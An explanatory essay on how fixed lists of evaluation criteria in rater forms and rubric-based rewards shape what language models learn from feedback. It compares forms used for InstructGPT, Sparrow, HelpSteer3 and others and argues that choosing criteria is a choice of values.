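# Fixed lists of evaluation criteria in AI feedback tools, and the values they build in

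## What is a fixed list of criteria, and how does it reach a model?

Companies train language models, the programs behind chatbots, partly on judgements of their answers. These judgements come from raters (people who judge outputs for training or evaluation) and AI judges (models that do the same job), and both usually work through a form. Many forms name the criteria, or qualities, on which to judge an answer, such as accuracy or brevity. A fixed list is the set of criteria on a form, chosen before the rater sees any output. On some forms, the model can learn from a rater's opinion of an answer only through this list.

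Suppose a user asks a chatbot why her bread keeps coming out flat. The answer is correct and complete, but it opens with the remark that most people learn this as children, and the rater finds it condescending. The form offers only three scales from 1 to 5, for accuracy, completeness and safety, so the rater enters three fives. A second answer with the same information and a civil tone also gets three fives. Any reward that developers compute from these ratings is therefore equal for both answers, and training can't push the model toward the civil one. The objection was lost when the rater filled in the form, before any machine learning took place. The rater could have protested by marking completeness down to 3, but that would have recorded a gap in the content that doesn't exist.

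Condescension is an off-list consideration here because it matters to the rater but matches no criterion on the form. Whether the rater's concern about it is permanently lost depends on what else the form collects and how developers turn the record into a reward.

### From judgements to a reward model

In reinforcement learning, a program produces outputs, each output gets a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. For a task like "answer helpfully", nobody knows how to write a formula for the reward. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) learned the reward from people instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. A neural network learned to predict their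 choices and then scored the rest of the program's behaviour, so people had to look at less than 1% of it.

OpenAI carried the method over to its language model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled outputs at a time. From these rankings the researchers fitted a reward model, which is a model trained on ratings to predict how good an output would be judged.
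3. The researchers then trained the policy (the language model that is meant to score highly) on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model standing in for the contractors. They subtracted a penalty when the policy drifted far from its starting point, to keep it from over-exploiting the reward model.

A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and each pair is a small piece of evidence about the scores. The usual way to use that evidence is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives answer A the score *a* and answer B the score *b*, then

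P(A preferred to B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

If A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that a rater prefers A. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of that probability. This loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if she chose B, so the adjustment is larger when she chose B. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 0.73.

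The formula uses only the rater's choice of answer. This has an advantage in the bread case. A rater can pick the civil answer because the other one is condescending, without having to name the fault, and over enough pairs a reward model can learn that condescending answers tend to lose. The drawback is that the record doesn't show why an answer won, and bad reasons for a choice affect the model in the same way as good ones. Reward models of this kind tend to favor length and formatting quirks, which *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives as one reason to look for an alternative.

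Developers can also train a reward model to predict criterion scores. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at NVIDIA (2024) trained one that outputs five scores, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They minimized the squared error between these scores and the raters' scores. If a model were trained this way on the three scales in the bread example, the two answers would have identical targets.

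### From a written rubric to a reward

A newer method does without a fitted reward model. Someone writes a rubric, a list of criteria, often with weights, against which to score an output. An AI judge then goes through the list and decides, criterion by criterion, whether the answer meets it. The reward, in the version that Gunjal and colleagues use, is the weighted share of criteria met:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

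Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Each w is a weight that sets how much the criterion counts in the total, which is called the rubric reward.

A fixed list is appealing partly because it can save money. Lambert puts the cost of one piece of human preference data at a dollar or more and that of one AI judgement at less than a cent. A fixed list, or rubric, also helps in areas such as medical advice, which lack the automatic checks available for mathematics and code, because it turns "is this good advice?" into questions that are nearly checkable. In the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, a language model used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question. The model being trained produced 16 answers per question, a small OpenAI model scored them, and the training algorithm made the better-scoring answers more likely.

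A rubric written for a single question is still a fixed list in the sense used here, because its author settles it before the answer exists. Tailoring helps. When Gunjal and colleagues applied one generic list to every question, the trained model did worse, which they attribute to the list missing what particular questions require. But even a tailored rubric covers only what its author thought of beforehand.

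*OPD Before RL* (2026) prints part of a rubric from OpenAI's medical benchmark HealthBench. The user's neck hurts from leaning over a phone, and he wants to fix his posture. One criterion gives 9 points for direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture. Another gives 6 points for advising him to limit texting time and encouraging calls instead. A third takes away 5 points if the answer doesn't recommend seeking professional help if symptoms such as tingling or weakness get worse.

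If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer with sound posture advice that mentions neither phone calls nor warning signs would score (9 − 5) / 15 = 0.27 on HealthBench, which divides the points earned by the positive points available. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives credit for each penalty avoided and divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values, so the same answer would score 9/20 = 0.45. Adding a line about when to see a doctor would raise the two scores to 0.60 and 0.70. A condescending tone would not lower either score. The treatment of very bad answers also varies. The scoring code in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) raises any negative total to zero, so an answer that earns only penalties gets the same score as one that earns nothing.

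In one variant, the AI judge reads the whole rubric and returns a single mark from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results this way. Such a judge could in principle lower the mark for condescension, but nobody could tell from the mark whether it had.

### What the designer of a form decides

Evaluation forms list few criteria partly for practical reasons. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), a project on public space, 18 participants compared pairs of images on six criteria. Showing all six at once tired them, so the researchers showed three at random each time, which left each criterion out of about half of the comparisons. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues note in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) that a longer rubric costs more money when the judge is an AI, because it needs more requests.

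**How the criteria are worded and divided.** Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, distinguish holistic rubrics (one overall judgement), analytic rubrics (several dimensions, each with its own score) and atomic rubrics (minimal yes-or-no propositions). The boundary of the last category is unclear. The 9-point neck criterion, for instance, takes a single yes or no but covers both symptom relief and better posture. Wording also affects whether raters can answer. Ouyang and colleagues at first had contractors mark whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the output contains violent content.

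**What answers the form allows.** A scale with an even number of points rules out a tie. Wang and colleagues left out "equally good" to make raters choose and look harder at small differences. Christiano and colleagues allowed it and counted a tie as half a vote for each side. Fine gradations may be discarded later anyway. Lambert describes an early eight-point preference scale whose answers the developers reduced to A or B before fitting the reward model. He also calls the effect of subtle interface changes "not well-studied". Some work addresses it directly, such as *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), a user study of six interfaces, including one that forces a full ranking and one that permits indifference.

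**How much each criterion counts.** *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of the rubric reward as a weighted sum, so someone has to choose the weights, even if they are all equal. Gunjal and colleagues set theirs by hand, at 1.0 for criteria labelled essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional and 0.9 for pitfalls to avoid. Instead of adding points, Yazdani and colleagues use a statistical model from test theory that treats the pattern of verdicts as evidence about one underlying quality. This changes how much each verdict counts, but the evidence still consists of verdicts on listed criteria.

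Lists also differ in **whether they have an escape option**, meaning a way to answer outside the list, such as "other", "cannot judge" or a comment box. The effect of this option depends on what researchers do with the answers. Contractors for Christiano and colleagues could declare two clips incomparable, and raters for Wang and colleagues could answer "Neither response is valid", but in both cases the researchers left those answers out of the training data. In a follow-up dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) dropped the whole sample if even one of its three to five raters chose that option. They also asked raters for a justification of one or two sentences, where the rater of the bread answer could write "condescending". However, a reward model fitted only to the preference scores does not use that justification. Escape options of this sort are useful for keeping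 bad data out of training, but they are a poor way to convey an unlisted objection to the model.

### Forms with and without an overall preference

An overall preference is a single judgement of which output is better, with no criteria named. Some forms collect only criterion scores, like the one in the bread example or the sliders in *The urban right to AI*. Others also collect an overall preference. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), raters first score each answer on dimensions such as factual grounding, safety and format, then compare whole answers side by side.

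The difference matters only if the overall preference goes into training, as it did for InstructGPT, the model that Ouyang and colleagues produced. The contractors also filled in a list of mostly yes-or-no fields about each output, but the researchers trained the reward model only on the rankings and used the fields for evaluation. A contractor who objected to an output's tone had no field for it but could still rank the output lower. By contrast, a rubric reward that adds up separate verdicts counts only the listed criteria.

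The best evidence on how often raters hold a preference that their scores don't show comes from Wang and colleagues, whose raters scored each answer on the five attributes and also chose between the answers. The choice mostly followed the helpfulness scores (the correlation was 0.90). Yet among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, the raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases, so the helpfulness score left out something they could see. The five attributes could still explain some of these preferences. A five-point scale is coarse, and two answers can both deserve a 3 for helpfulness when one is slightly more helpful, which is roughly how the researchers explain the result. The answers could also differ on the other four attributes, which may account for some of the preferences.

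A rater's overall preference can also be lost. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar of up to five preferences and discarded the pair if those three still differed too much. They also set aside the 22% of samples in which the average rounded to zero. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. If the low agreement came from carelessness, the filter removed noise. But it treats a rater who alone objects to a condescending answer the same way as a careless rater, and removes her preference too.

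## Which criteria have developers put on their forms?

Nearly every published form has an item for whether an answer is true and another for whether it does what the user asked. The lists otherwise differ a good deal. One has four criteria and an overall choice, while another has 39 reasons to tick. A feature that counts against an answer on one form can count for it on another. The developers took their criteria from different sources, which probably explains some of the variation.

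### Where the criteria came from

OpenAI worked downward from three broad goals. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues adopted an existing definition of an aligned model as one that is helpful, honest and harmless, and ended up with a form of 12 entries. The first was a score from 1 to 7 for overall quality. The other 11 were yes-or-no fields. Contractors marked whether the output:

- failed to follow the instruction
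- was inappropriate for a customer assistant
- contained a hallucination (made-up information)
- satisfied the constraints in the instruction
- contained sexual content
- contained violent content
- encouraged, or failed to discourage, violence, abuse, terrorism or self-harm
- denigrated a protected class
- gave harmful advice
- expressed an opinion
- expressed a moral judgement

The contractors' written instructions for the final evaluations covered more than these fields. In them, the researchers defined harm to include damage to property, the environment and institutions, and gave kindness and respect as examples of harmless behaviour. If a contractor noticed that some gardening advice would poison a stream, she could count that as harm under the instructions, but the only field that fit was "gives harmful advice". Ticking it would leave the same record as ticking it for advice to take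 a dangerous dose of medicine.

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) lists 23 rules that DeepMind researchers wrote for a chatbot called Sparrow. Seven rules forbid stereotypes, threats, insults and other hateful language. Four bar Sparrow from posing as a person, for example by claiming to have a body or feelings. Seven come under misinformation, a heading that also covers medical, legal and financial advice. Four concern helpfulness, and one is a general rule against harm. The researchers took most of the harm rules from published taxonomies of risks and abusive language, and an in-house legal expert helped with the rules on professional advice. They based the helpfulness rules (make sense, stay on topic, address the user's query, don't repeat yourself) on mistakes they saw the model make before training.

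Glaese and colleagues write that they "did not aim for completeness" and that the list would need substantial expansion before real-world use. They left out doxing, the publication of someone's private details, because they didn't see how to formulate it as a rule. They also left out social, linguistic and environmental justice because those goals need remedies other than rules and reinforcement learning. Each rule had to be short and understandable without context, so the format partly determined which criteria the form included.

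Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by the basis for their criteria: the requirements of the task, a model's observed behaviour, or outside knowledge such as professional standards. Sparrow's list mixes observed behaviour with outside knowledge. HealthBench, the medical benchmark with the neck-pain example, uses criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations. The criteria therefore have professional authority on matters like warning signs, but it is less obvious that physicians are the right people to decide how many points a friendly tone deserves.

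Developers can also take their criteria from raters. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, built a tool in which raters highlight passages they like or dislike and tick the reasons. The reasons came from a pilot in which three raters marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers grouped these explanations into themes and turned the themes into 20 checkboxes for liking a passage and 19 for disliking it. Four new raters then used the finished form.

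This procedure lets people say what matters to them before anyone fixes the list. The list still depends on who took part and what they read. The form has no box for an objection that none of the three raised, and all the answers they read came from one setting, in which a model answers a question using a supplied document. CH-Wang and colleagues say that tutoring, therapy or social conversation would presumably need new lists.

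### Types of error and attribute scales

Some developers list criteria because whole answers are hard to compare. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) cites earlier research in which people struggled to compare outputs reliably when each had a different mixture of faults. If one answer has a false date and the other wanders off topic, it is easier to locate the false statement than to decide which answer is better. The method therefore has raters mark the location and type of each error, and trains a separate reward model for each type.

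Other datasets use attribute scales, which apply to the whole answer. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 scored about 256,000 responses from 1 to 5 on four criteria and explained its scores. Reward models that the developers trained on this data alone beat other open-source reward models by more than 6 percent in accuracy. Adding other open datasets raised accuracy by a further 3.1 percent with UltraFeedback's overall scores and 4.2 percent with its criterion scores. The criterion scores therefore helped a little more, at least on the benchmarks the developers chose.

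For *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA kept human raters, who scored responses on the five attributes named earlier, from helpfulness to verbosity. *ORBIT* (2026), a later study that uses the data, gives the scale as 0 to 4. All the raters lived in the United States, and the developers warn that the scores may reflect what Americans find helpful. NVIDIA used the scores to train a model that let users set how wordy and how complex its answers should be. A high score for complexity or verbosity therefore only describes an answer, while a high score for any of the other three attributes, such as correctness, means the answer is better in that respect.

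Scores on five scales may not reflect five separate opinions. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the next version of the dataset, reports how closely each attribute tracked overall helpfulness. On a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation, correctness reached 0.94, coherence 0.50, complexity 0.18 and verbosity 0.06. Correctness scores alone therefore account for nearly 90% of the variation in helpfulness scores. This could mean that the raters cared about correctness above all, or that they formed a general impression and entered it on both scales.

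By 2025 the form had grown. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues kept five similar scales and added 12 checkboxes under correctness and coherence, such as "contains unwarranted refusal" and "contains repetitions". They also recruited more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, although over half of those who did the general tasks were in the United States. Several pages of guidelines define what each score means. If a user writes in Chinese, the rater takes two points off for coherence when the model replies in English and four when it replies in Japanese. The reason given in the guidelines is that the user can reasonably be assumed to be fluent in English. The coherence score therefore contains an assumption about which languages people know, which isn't apparent from the word "coherence" on the form.

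*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), by contrast, gave its 1,500 participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. They rated answers on a fixed list of attributes, but each participant decided what the words meant. They could also comment in open text. The researchers wanted to record how people differ, especially on controversial and value-laden subjects, and they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it.

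*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses one of the shortest lists: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness and safety. Its 15 raters compared pairs of answers in seven languages on each criterion, then chose the better answer overall, and explained each of the five choices in two or three sentences. The developers use these comparisons to test AI judges and ask others not to train judges or reward models on them.

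The table sets out five of these forms in full.

| Form | Who wrote the list | Criteria | Escape options | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI researchers | Overall quality; following the instruction; meeting constraints; hallucination; suitability for a customer assistant; sexual content; violent content; encouraging violence or self-harm; denigrating a protected class; harmful advice; opinion; moral judgement | Skip button; ties | Rankings only, without ties |
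| Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues | DeepMind researchers, with published taxonomies and a legal expert | 23 rules on stereotypes, hate and harassment; posing as human; misinformation and professional advice; general harm; sense, relevance, responsiveness and repetition | "Unsure"; skipping a rule for well-being; a catch-all rule for hateful language; a mark for "all responses are low quality" | Rule judgements and overall preferences |
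| HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues | NVIDIA researchers | Correctness and completeness; coherence and clarity; simple or complex language; succinct or verbose language; overall helpfulness; 12 checkboxes for specific faults | 11 flags for skipping a task; "Neither response is valid"; written justifications | Preferences; helpfulness scores for one kind of reward model |
| Span-highlighting tool, CH-Wang and colleagues | The researchers, from pilot raters' comments | 20 reasons to like a passage and 19 to dislike it, covering usefulness, sources, content, and craft and style | "Other" with a text box | Yes, through rewritten answers |
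| PRIMEAPE, Mikhailov and colleagues | The researchers | Relevance; naturalness; truthfulness; safety; overall quality | Tie; "I am not sure"; rejecting the example; comment box | None intended |

### Which answers reached the training signal

Sparrow's developers used the listed criteria most directly. A rater saw one rule, tried to steer the chatbot into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. From these records Glaese and colleagues trained a model to estimate, for any rule and any dialogue, the probability of a violation. Other raters picked the best of several responses, with no rule in view. The reward for an answer was then:

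reward = preference score + average of the rule scores − penalties for length and bad formatting

The researchers put the preference and rule scores on a common scale before adding them. The rule score is an average, so each rule counts for less as the list grows. With all 23 rules included, each supplies 1/23 of the average, so the rule against threats weighs as much as the rule against repetition. A separate length penalty rewards brevity by deducting a small amount for every token (a word or piece of a word), whether or not any rater found the answer too long.

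A criterion can also be on the list and have little effect. Training didn't reduce violations of Sparrow's rules on stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. The researchers suggest this is partly because they had collected less data on these rules, out of concern for the well-being of the raters who would have had to provoke and read such material.

Most of the escape options let a rater decline to judge. Examples are "Unsure" on Sparrow's form, "I am not sure" on PRIMEAPE's, and the Skip button on InstructGPT's, which is meant for tasks too unclear to rate. A rater with an unlisted objection needs a different kind of option, such as an "Other" box, a comment field or a catch-all item. Sparrow's form has a catch-all, but only for hateful language that fits none of the specific rules. The HelpSteer3 guidelines have a much broader one, because they define overall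 helpfulness as covering the other four scales and any relevant consideration "not captured yet".

Few figures exist on how often raters use these options. CH-Wang and colleagues report that raters ticked 5,520 reasons in total, but not how many were "Other". Mikhailov and colleagues report that raters rejected 245 of 2,450 comparisons, or 10%. Their guidelines told raters to reject an example if it needed specialised knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking, if the instruction was unclear, if either model refused to answer, or if they didn't feel confident.

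The rejection rate varied widely around that average. Judging by the sizes of the seven language sets, raters rejected 114 of the 200 Spanish comparisons and 97 of the 200 French ones, but only 8 of the 1,250 English ones and none in Hindi, Urdu or Yoruba. The non-English sets all started from translations of the same 20 instructions. The models' answers differed between languages, which may account for some of the gap, but a range from 0% to 57% suggests that the teams also differed in how readily they rejected comparisons. A low rejection rate therefore may not mean that a form suits its raters.

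Developers' uses of escape answers vary as much as the options themselves. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, then dropped the tied pairs from training. Glaese and colleagues dropped "unsure" ratings when they calculated how often Sparrow broke its rules, but when a rater marked all the responses in a comparison as low quality, they used that answer to push the responses' scores below zero. On the HelpSteer3 form, the nearest equivalent is "Neither response is valid", which instead removes the whole sample from the data.

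Comments usually aren't used in training either. Raters for HelpSteer3 had to write 50 to 250 words on why each answer deserved its helpfulness score, in addition to a short justification of their preference. Under the guidelines, they had to start with a prescribed sentence and avoid first-person statements such as "I think that...". A rater could still report that an answer was condescending, but only as a property of the answer, not as her own reaction. Besides the reward model that learned only from preferences, Wang and colleagues trained one that writes an analysis before it gives its scores. This model learned to predict both the preferences and the helpfulness scores, so an unlisted objection could influence it if that objection had led the rater to give a lower helpfulness score.

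The span-highlighting tool does give written comments a path into training. A rater might highlight the remark in the bread answer that most people learn this as children, tick "Other" and write "condescending". A language model receives the answer with all of her highlights and reasons, and rewrites one disliked passage at a time. Each rewrite gives a pair of answers, before and after, and training teaches the model to prefer the later one. Her comment can therefore affect training without matching any criterion, as long as the rewriting model can interpret it.

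Collecting this feedback took 455 seconds per pair of answers, about 9% longer than the 419 seconds for a plain choice between them. In tests with human judges, the model trained on the rewrites scored 1,634 on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess), and the model trained on plain choices scored 1,465. That gap means the first model would win about 73% of direct comparisons. Because the tests evaluated the method as a whole, they can't show what the checkboxes or the "Other" box contributed. CH-Wang and colleagues ask whether raters could have skipped the reasons and left the model to guess what was wrong with a passage. They also suggest letting chatbot users mark passages this way, which would give more detail than a thumbs up or thumbs down.

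### Criteria that recur and criteria that are rare

All five forms in the table cover truth and responsiveness to the request. Truth appears as "hallucination" on InstructGPT's form, "be plausible" on Sparrow's, "correctness" on HelpSteer3's, "factually wrong" on the highlighting tool's and "truthfulness" on PRIMEAPE's. These criteria differ slightly. For example, Sparrow's rule forbids only obviously false statements, so a plausible error doesn't break it. Three of the forms, Sparrow's, HelpSteer3's and the highlighting tool's, also cover repetition or wordiness.

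Four of the forms include a criterion for harmful or offensive content. The exception is HelpSteer3, whose scales and checkboxes have no item for safety. Its developers first filtered out potentially unsafe material, and its raters flag and skip any request for unsafe content or for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The form therefore yields no judgements on how a model should handle such requests.

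Even a shared criterion can give different results from one group of raters to the next. PRIMEAPE's raters called 38% of pairs a tie on naturalness, but the figure was 2.5% in Hindi and 95% in French. Some criteria also separate two answers more often than others. Raters saw no difference in safety in 95% of pairs and no difference in truthfulness in 72%, but they called only 14% overall ties. In about a tenth of the comparisons, they preferred one answer on one criterion and the other answer on a different criterion.

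Several items appear on only one of the five lists. Only HelpSteer3 has a box for unwarranted refusals. Only the highlighting tool has boxes for answers that are one-sided, for answers that are engaging and "maybe even a little funny", and for passages that the rater simply disagrees with. PRIMEAPE is the only form on which raters choose the more human-like answer. That criterion concerns flow and tone, so it doesn't contradict Sparrow's rules against claiming to be human, but a model trained on both would have to learn to write like a person without claiming to be human.

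The lists diverge most clearly in how they treat opinions. Sparrow must not claim to have opinions. InstructGPT's contractors recorded whether an output expressed an opinion, in a neutrally worded field. The highlighting tool includes "it offers an opinion" among the reasons for liking a passage.

Raters would also record the condescending bread answer differently on each form. The highlighting tool has a box for a tone or style that doesn't match the rater's expectations. PRIMEAPE's guidelines mention respectful answers under safety, where most people wouldn't look for the problem. A strict rater might call the remark insulting under Sparrow's rules, or inappropriate for a customer assistant on InstructGPT's form. On the HelpSteer3 form, the condescension fits only under overall helpfulness.

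Some considerations that a thoughtful person might raise have hardly any items of their own:

**Respect for the user's autonomy.** None of the five forms has an item for whether an answer leaves the decision to the user or pressures her toward a particular choice. Sparrow's rules come closest. One forbids assumptions about the user that the dialogue doesn't support, and another forbids building a relationship with the user, which the researchers base on the risk that people will rely too much on a system that seems human. The highlighting tool's reasons include liking a passage because it suggests possibilities and disliking one because it offers too many, but both concern the passage's usefulness.

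**Effects on third parties.** Other people appear on the lists mainly as targets of insults, threats, violence or prejudice. Suppose a user asks how to get rid of tree roots from next door, and the answer recommends a poison that would kill the neighbour's tree. "Gives harmful advice" would cover this, as would PRIMEAPE's safety criterion and Sparrow's general rule, which mentions harm to "the user or otherwise". But in each case the rater has to think of the neighbour without being prompted. In the highlighting tool, the only box that fits is "Other".

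**Fairness.** InstructGPT's form has a field for denigrating a protected class, and Sparrow's rules cover stereotypes and microaggressions. No form has an item for whether the model treats different people alike. A rater probably couldn't fill one in, because she sees one dialogue or a few answers at a time, and unequal treatment may show only across thousands of them. Glaese and colleagues tested for such patterns separately. One test included questions that don't contain enough information to answer, where a model that guesses may fall back on a stereotype. After reinforcement learning, Sparrow said "I don't know" less often, and its accuracy on these questions fell from 87% to 65%, even though it followed most of its rules better.

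## In what sense is the choice of criteria a choice of values?

If a form has no item for the user's autonomy, that doesn't prove its developers thought autonomy unimportant. They may have run short of space, or the idea may never have come up. The claim that a list of criteria contains a choice of values therefore needs an argument that works whatever the developers intended:

1. A form can't list everything that could matter about an answer.
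2. Different people could draw up different lists and give good reasons for each.
3. Two defensible lists can pick different winners from the same set of answers.
4. Whoever chooses between such lists therefore settles, for the purposes of training, what counts as a good answer.

### How well the steps hold up

Raters' patience and the cost of AI judgements limit the length of a form. But even a form of unlimited length would leave things out, because people often don't know what they care about in an answer until they have read some. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes how developers who graded a model's outputs kept changing their criteria as they went, and calls this "criteria drift". *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern among experts and lay users, but raises the question of how far they were just reacting to the particular outputs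 they saw. Either way, a list written before the outputs exist is likely to differ from one written afterwards.

Some evidence for the second step comes from AI judges. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judges from different companies score pieces of writing. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was only 0.22 for one model's writing and 0.25 for another's. When the researchers gave all three judges the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still let them write their own criteria, the correlations rose to 0.54 and 0.70.

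This shows that the judges' lists differed, but not that every list was defensible, since the study had no human ratings to compare them with. Some of the disagreement looks like plain error. One judge gave 9.9 out of 10 to a pitch for a tutoring company in China, while another gave it 3.7 because the finances didn't add up and the plan ignored a government ban on the business. Gothic horror stories offer a better example of two defensible lists, since one critic might look for dread and another for psychological ambiguity. Song and colleagues point out that there is no ground truth about which should come first.

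The third step has the most direct support. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had one language model write three rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks, using the same instructions. An AI judge then used each rubric to score four patches (proposed changes to the code) per task. Any two of the rubrics ranked the four patches identically in only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks. Inconsistent judging explains little of this disagreement, because scores varied about four times as much between rubrics as between repeat judgements with the same rubric. On average, though, the three sets of rubrics were about equally good at separating patches that passed the software's tests from patches that failed, with a passing patch outscoring a failing one for the same task 82% to 84% of the time.

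Those rubrics differed by accident. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) examines a difference that is easier to recognise as one of values. UltraFeedback's four criteria are helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a popular version of the dataset reduces the scores to one "chosen" and one "rejected" answer per prompt. In a sample of 500 pairs, two general-purpose reward models agreed with the dataset's choice 73.0% and 74.6% of the time, while a scorer trained on safety data agreed only 45.2% of the time, slightly below chance. Many pairs probably don't differ in safety at all, in which case the scorer's choice between them means little, so the low agreement doesn't show that most of the chosen answers are unsafe. But if a developer had included safety in the criteria, some of the other pairs could well have had different winners.

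The fourth step holds only where there is no independent way to decide between the lists. Once a developer has decided that code should pass its tests, which rubric best predicts that is a factual question. No comparable check exists for a horror story, or for how to address someone whose bread keeps coming out flat. In those cases, the choice of list depends on a view of what matters, even if the developer copied the list from an earlier form.

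### Including a criterion and defining it

Two developers can put the same word on a form and mean different things by it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one rater may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. Suppose a user writes that her employer has passed her over for promotion for the third time and asks what to do. The most helpful answer under the first reading explains how companies usually make these decisions. Under the second, it acknowledges how discouraging this must be and helps her think about whether she wants to stay. Under the third, it drafts an email asking her manager for a meeting.

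The definition of a criterion can therefore exclude a consideration as effectively as omitting the criterion would. If the guidelines define helpfulness as the amount of relevant information, the supportive answer gets no credit for its support, just as if the form had no helpfulness scale. But this exclusion is harder to notice, because the form still lists "helpfulness".

Developers can also leave the word undefined. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical paper on the role of raters in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argues that criteria as thin as "avoid harmfulness" hardly encode the designers' preferences. That seems right about the definition of harm, but the designers still chose to ask about harm rather than, say, autonomy. Raters then have to supply their own definitions, so the average of their scores may combine answers to different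 questions. As Ghafouri and colleagues note, checking raters for consistency won't reveal this problem. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still rate consistently.

An AI judge has to pick one reading of an ambiguous criterion. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT, which relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints" and "appropriate coverage". Different political traditions understand these terms differently. The judge settles on one meaning and returns a score that looks like a neutral application of the rubric, an effect the researchers call "normative smuggling". More precise definitions would help, but borderline cases would remain.

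### What "hidden" can mean

People may make a value choice without noticing it. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values, published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", 82% treated preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% named no specific group of people whose values should count. Many adopted helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as ready-made goals. These figures involve some judgement, since two readers of the same paper agreed only about 75% of the time on whether it defined values. Researchers can also notice a choice without writing about it. Still, since they rarely say what they mean by values, they probably make many of these choices by default.

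The choice may also be invisible to raters. They can see which criteria are on the form, but not which ones the developers considered and dropped, or how the scores are used. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The researchers told them that their ratings would help train future models, but used only toxicity and emotional awareness in the training experiments. Because the five scales were identical, raters couldn't tell from them that three of their scores wouldn't affect the model.

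Finally, developers may not disclose the choice to the public. Even publishing the names of the criteria isn't always enough. Someone who sees only the word "coherence" on NVIDIA's form, for instance, wouldn't know about the guidelines' rule on replies in the wrong language. The documentation template for AI judges in *LLJ Cards* (2026) therefore includes the concept, the criteria with their definitions, and the criteria's limitations.

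The concern that a list contains a hidden value choice is greatest when another defensible list would have produced a different model and an outsider could not tell this from the published documents.

Sparrow's rules are a value choice by this test, because the rule scores went into the reward and different rules would probably have produced a different chatbot. The developers published the rules, along with some of the topics they had left out. In contrast, the researchers used the checkboxes on InstructGPT's form only for evaluation, so changing them would probably have had little effect on the model. The place to look for InstructGPT's values is the guidance that contractors followed when they wrote example answers and ranked outputs.

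The first question is hard to answer with confidence because it requires at least two models trained in the same way on different lists. Gerek and colleagues compare only scores. Song and colleagues trained one reward model on preferences based on a benchmark's checklist, and another on preferences from judges who first set out what they knew about the subject and then wrote their own rubrics. With the first, quality peaked at step 400 of training and then declined. With the second, it held up until step 1,200. The judges' extra preparation could explain this difference just as well as the change of criteria. Ali and colleagues also trained models, but they varied other features of the form, not the list of criteria. They found that these features can matter a good deal. Ratings on a five-point scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than yes-or-no ratings did, and keeping every rater's judgement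 reduced it about 53% more than majority voting did.

### What are raters for?

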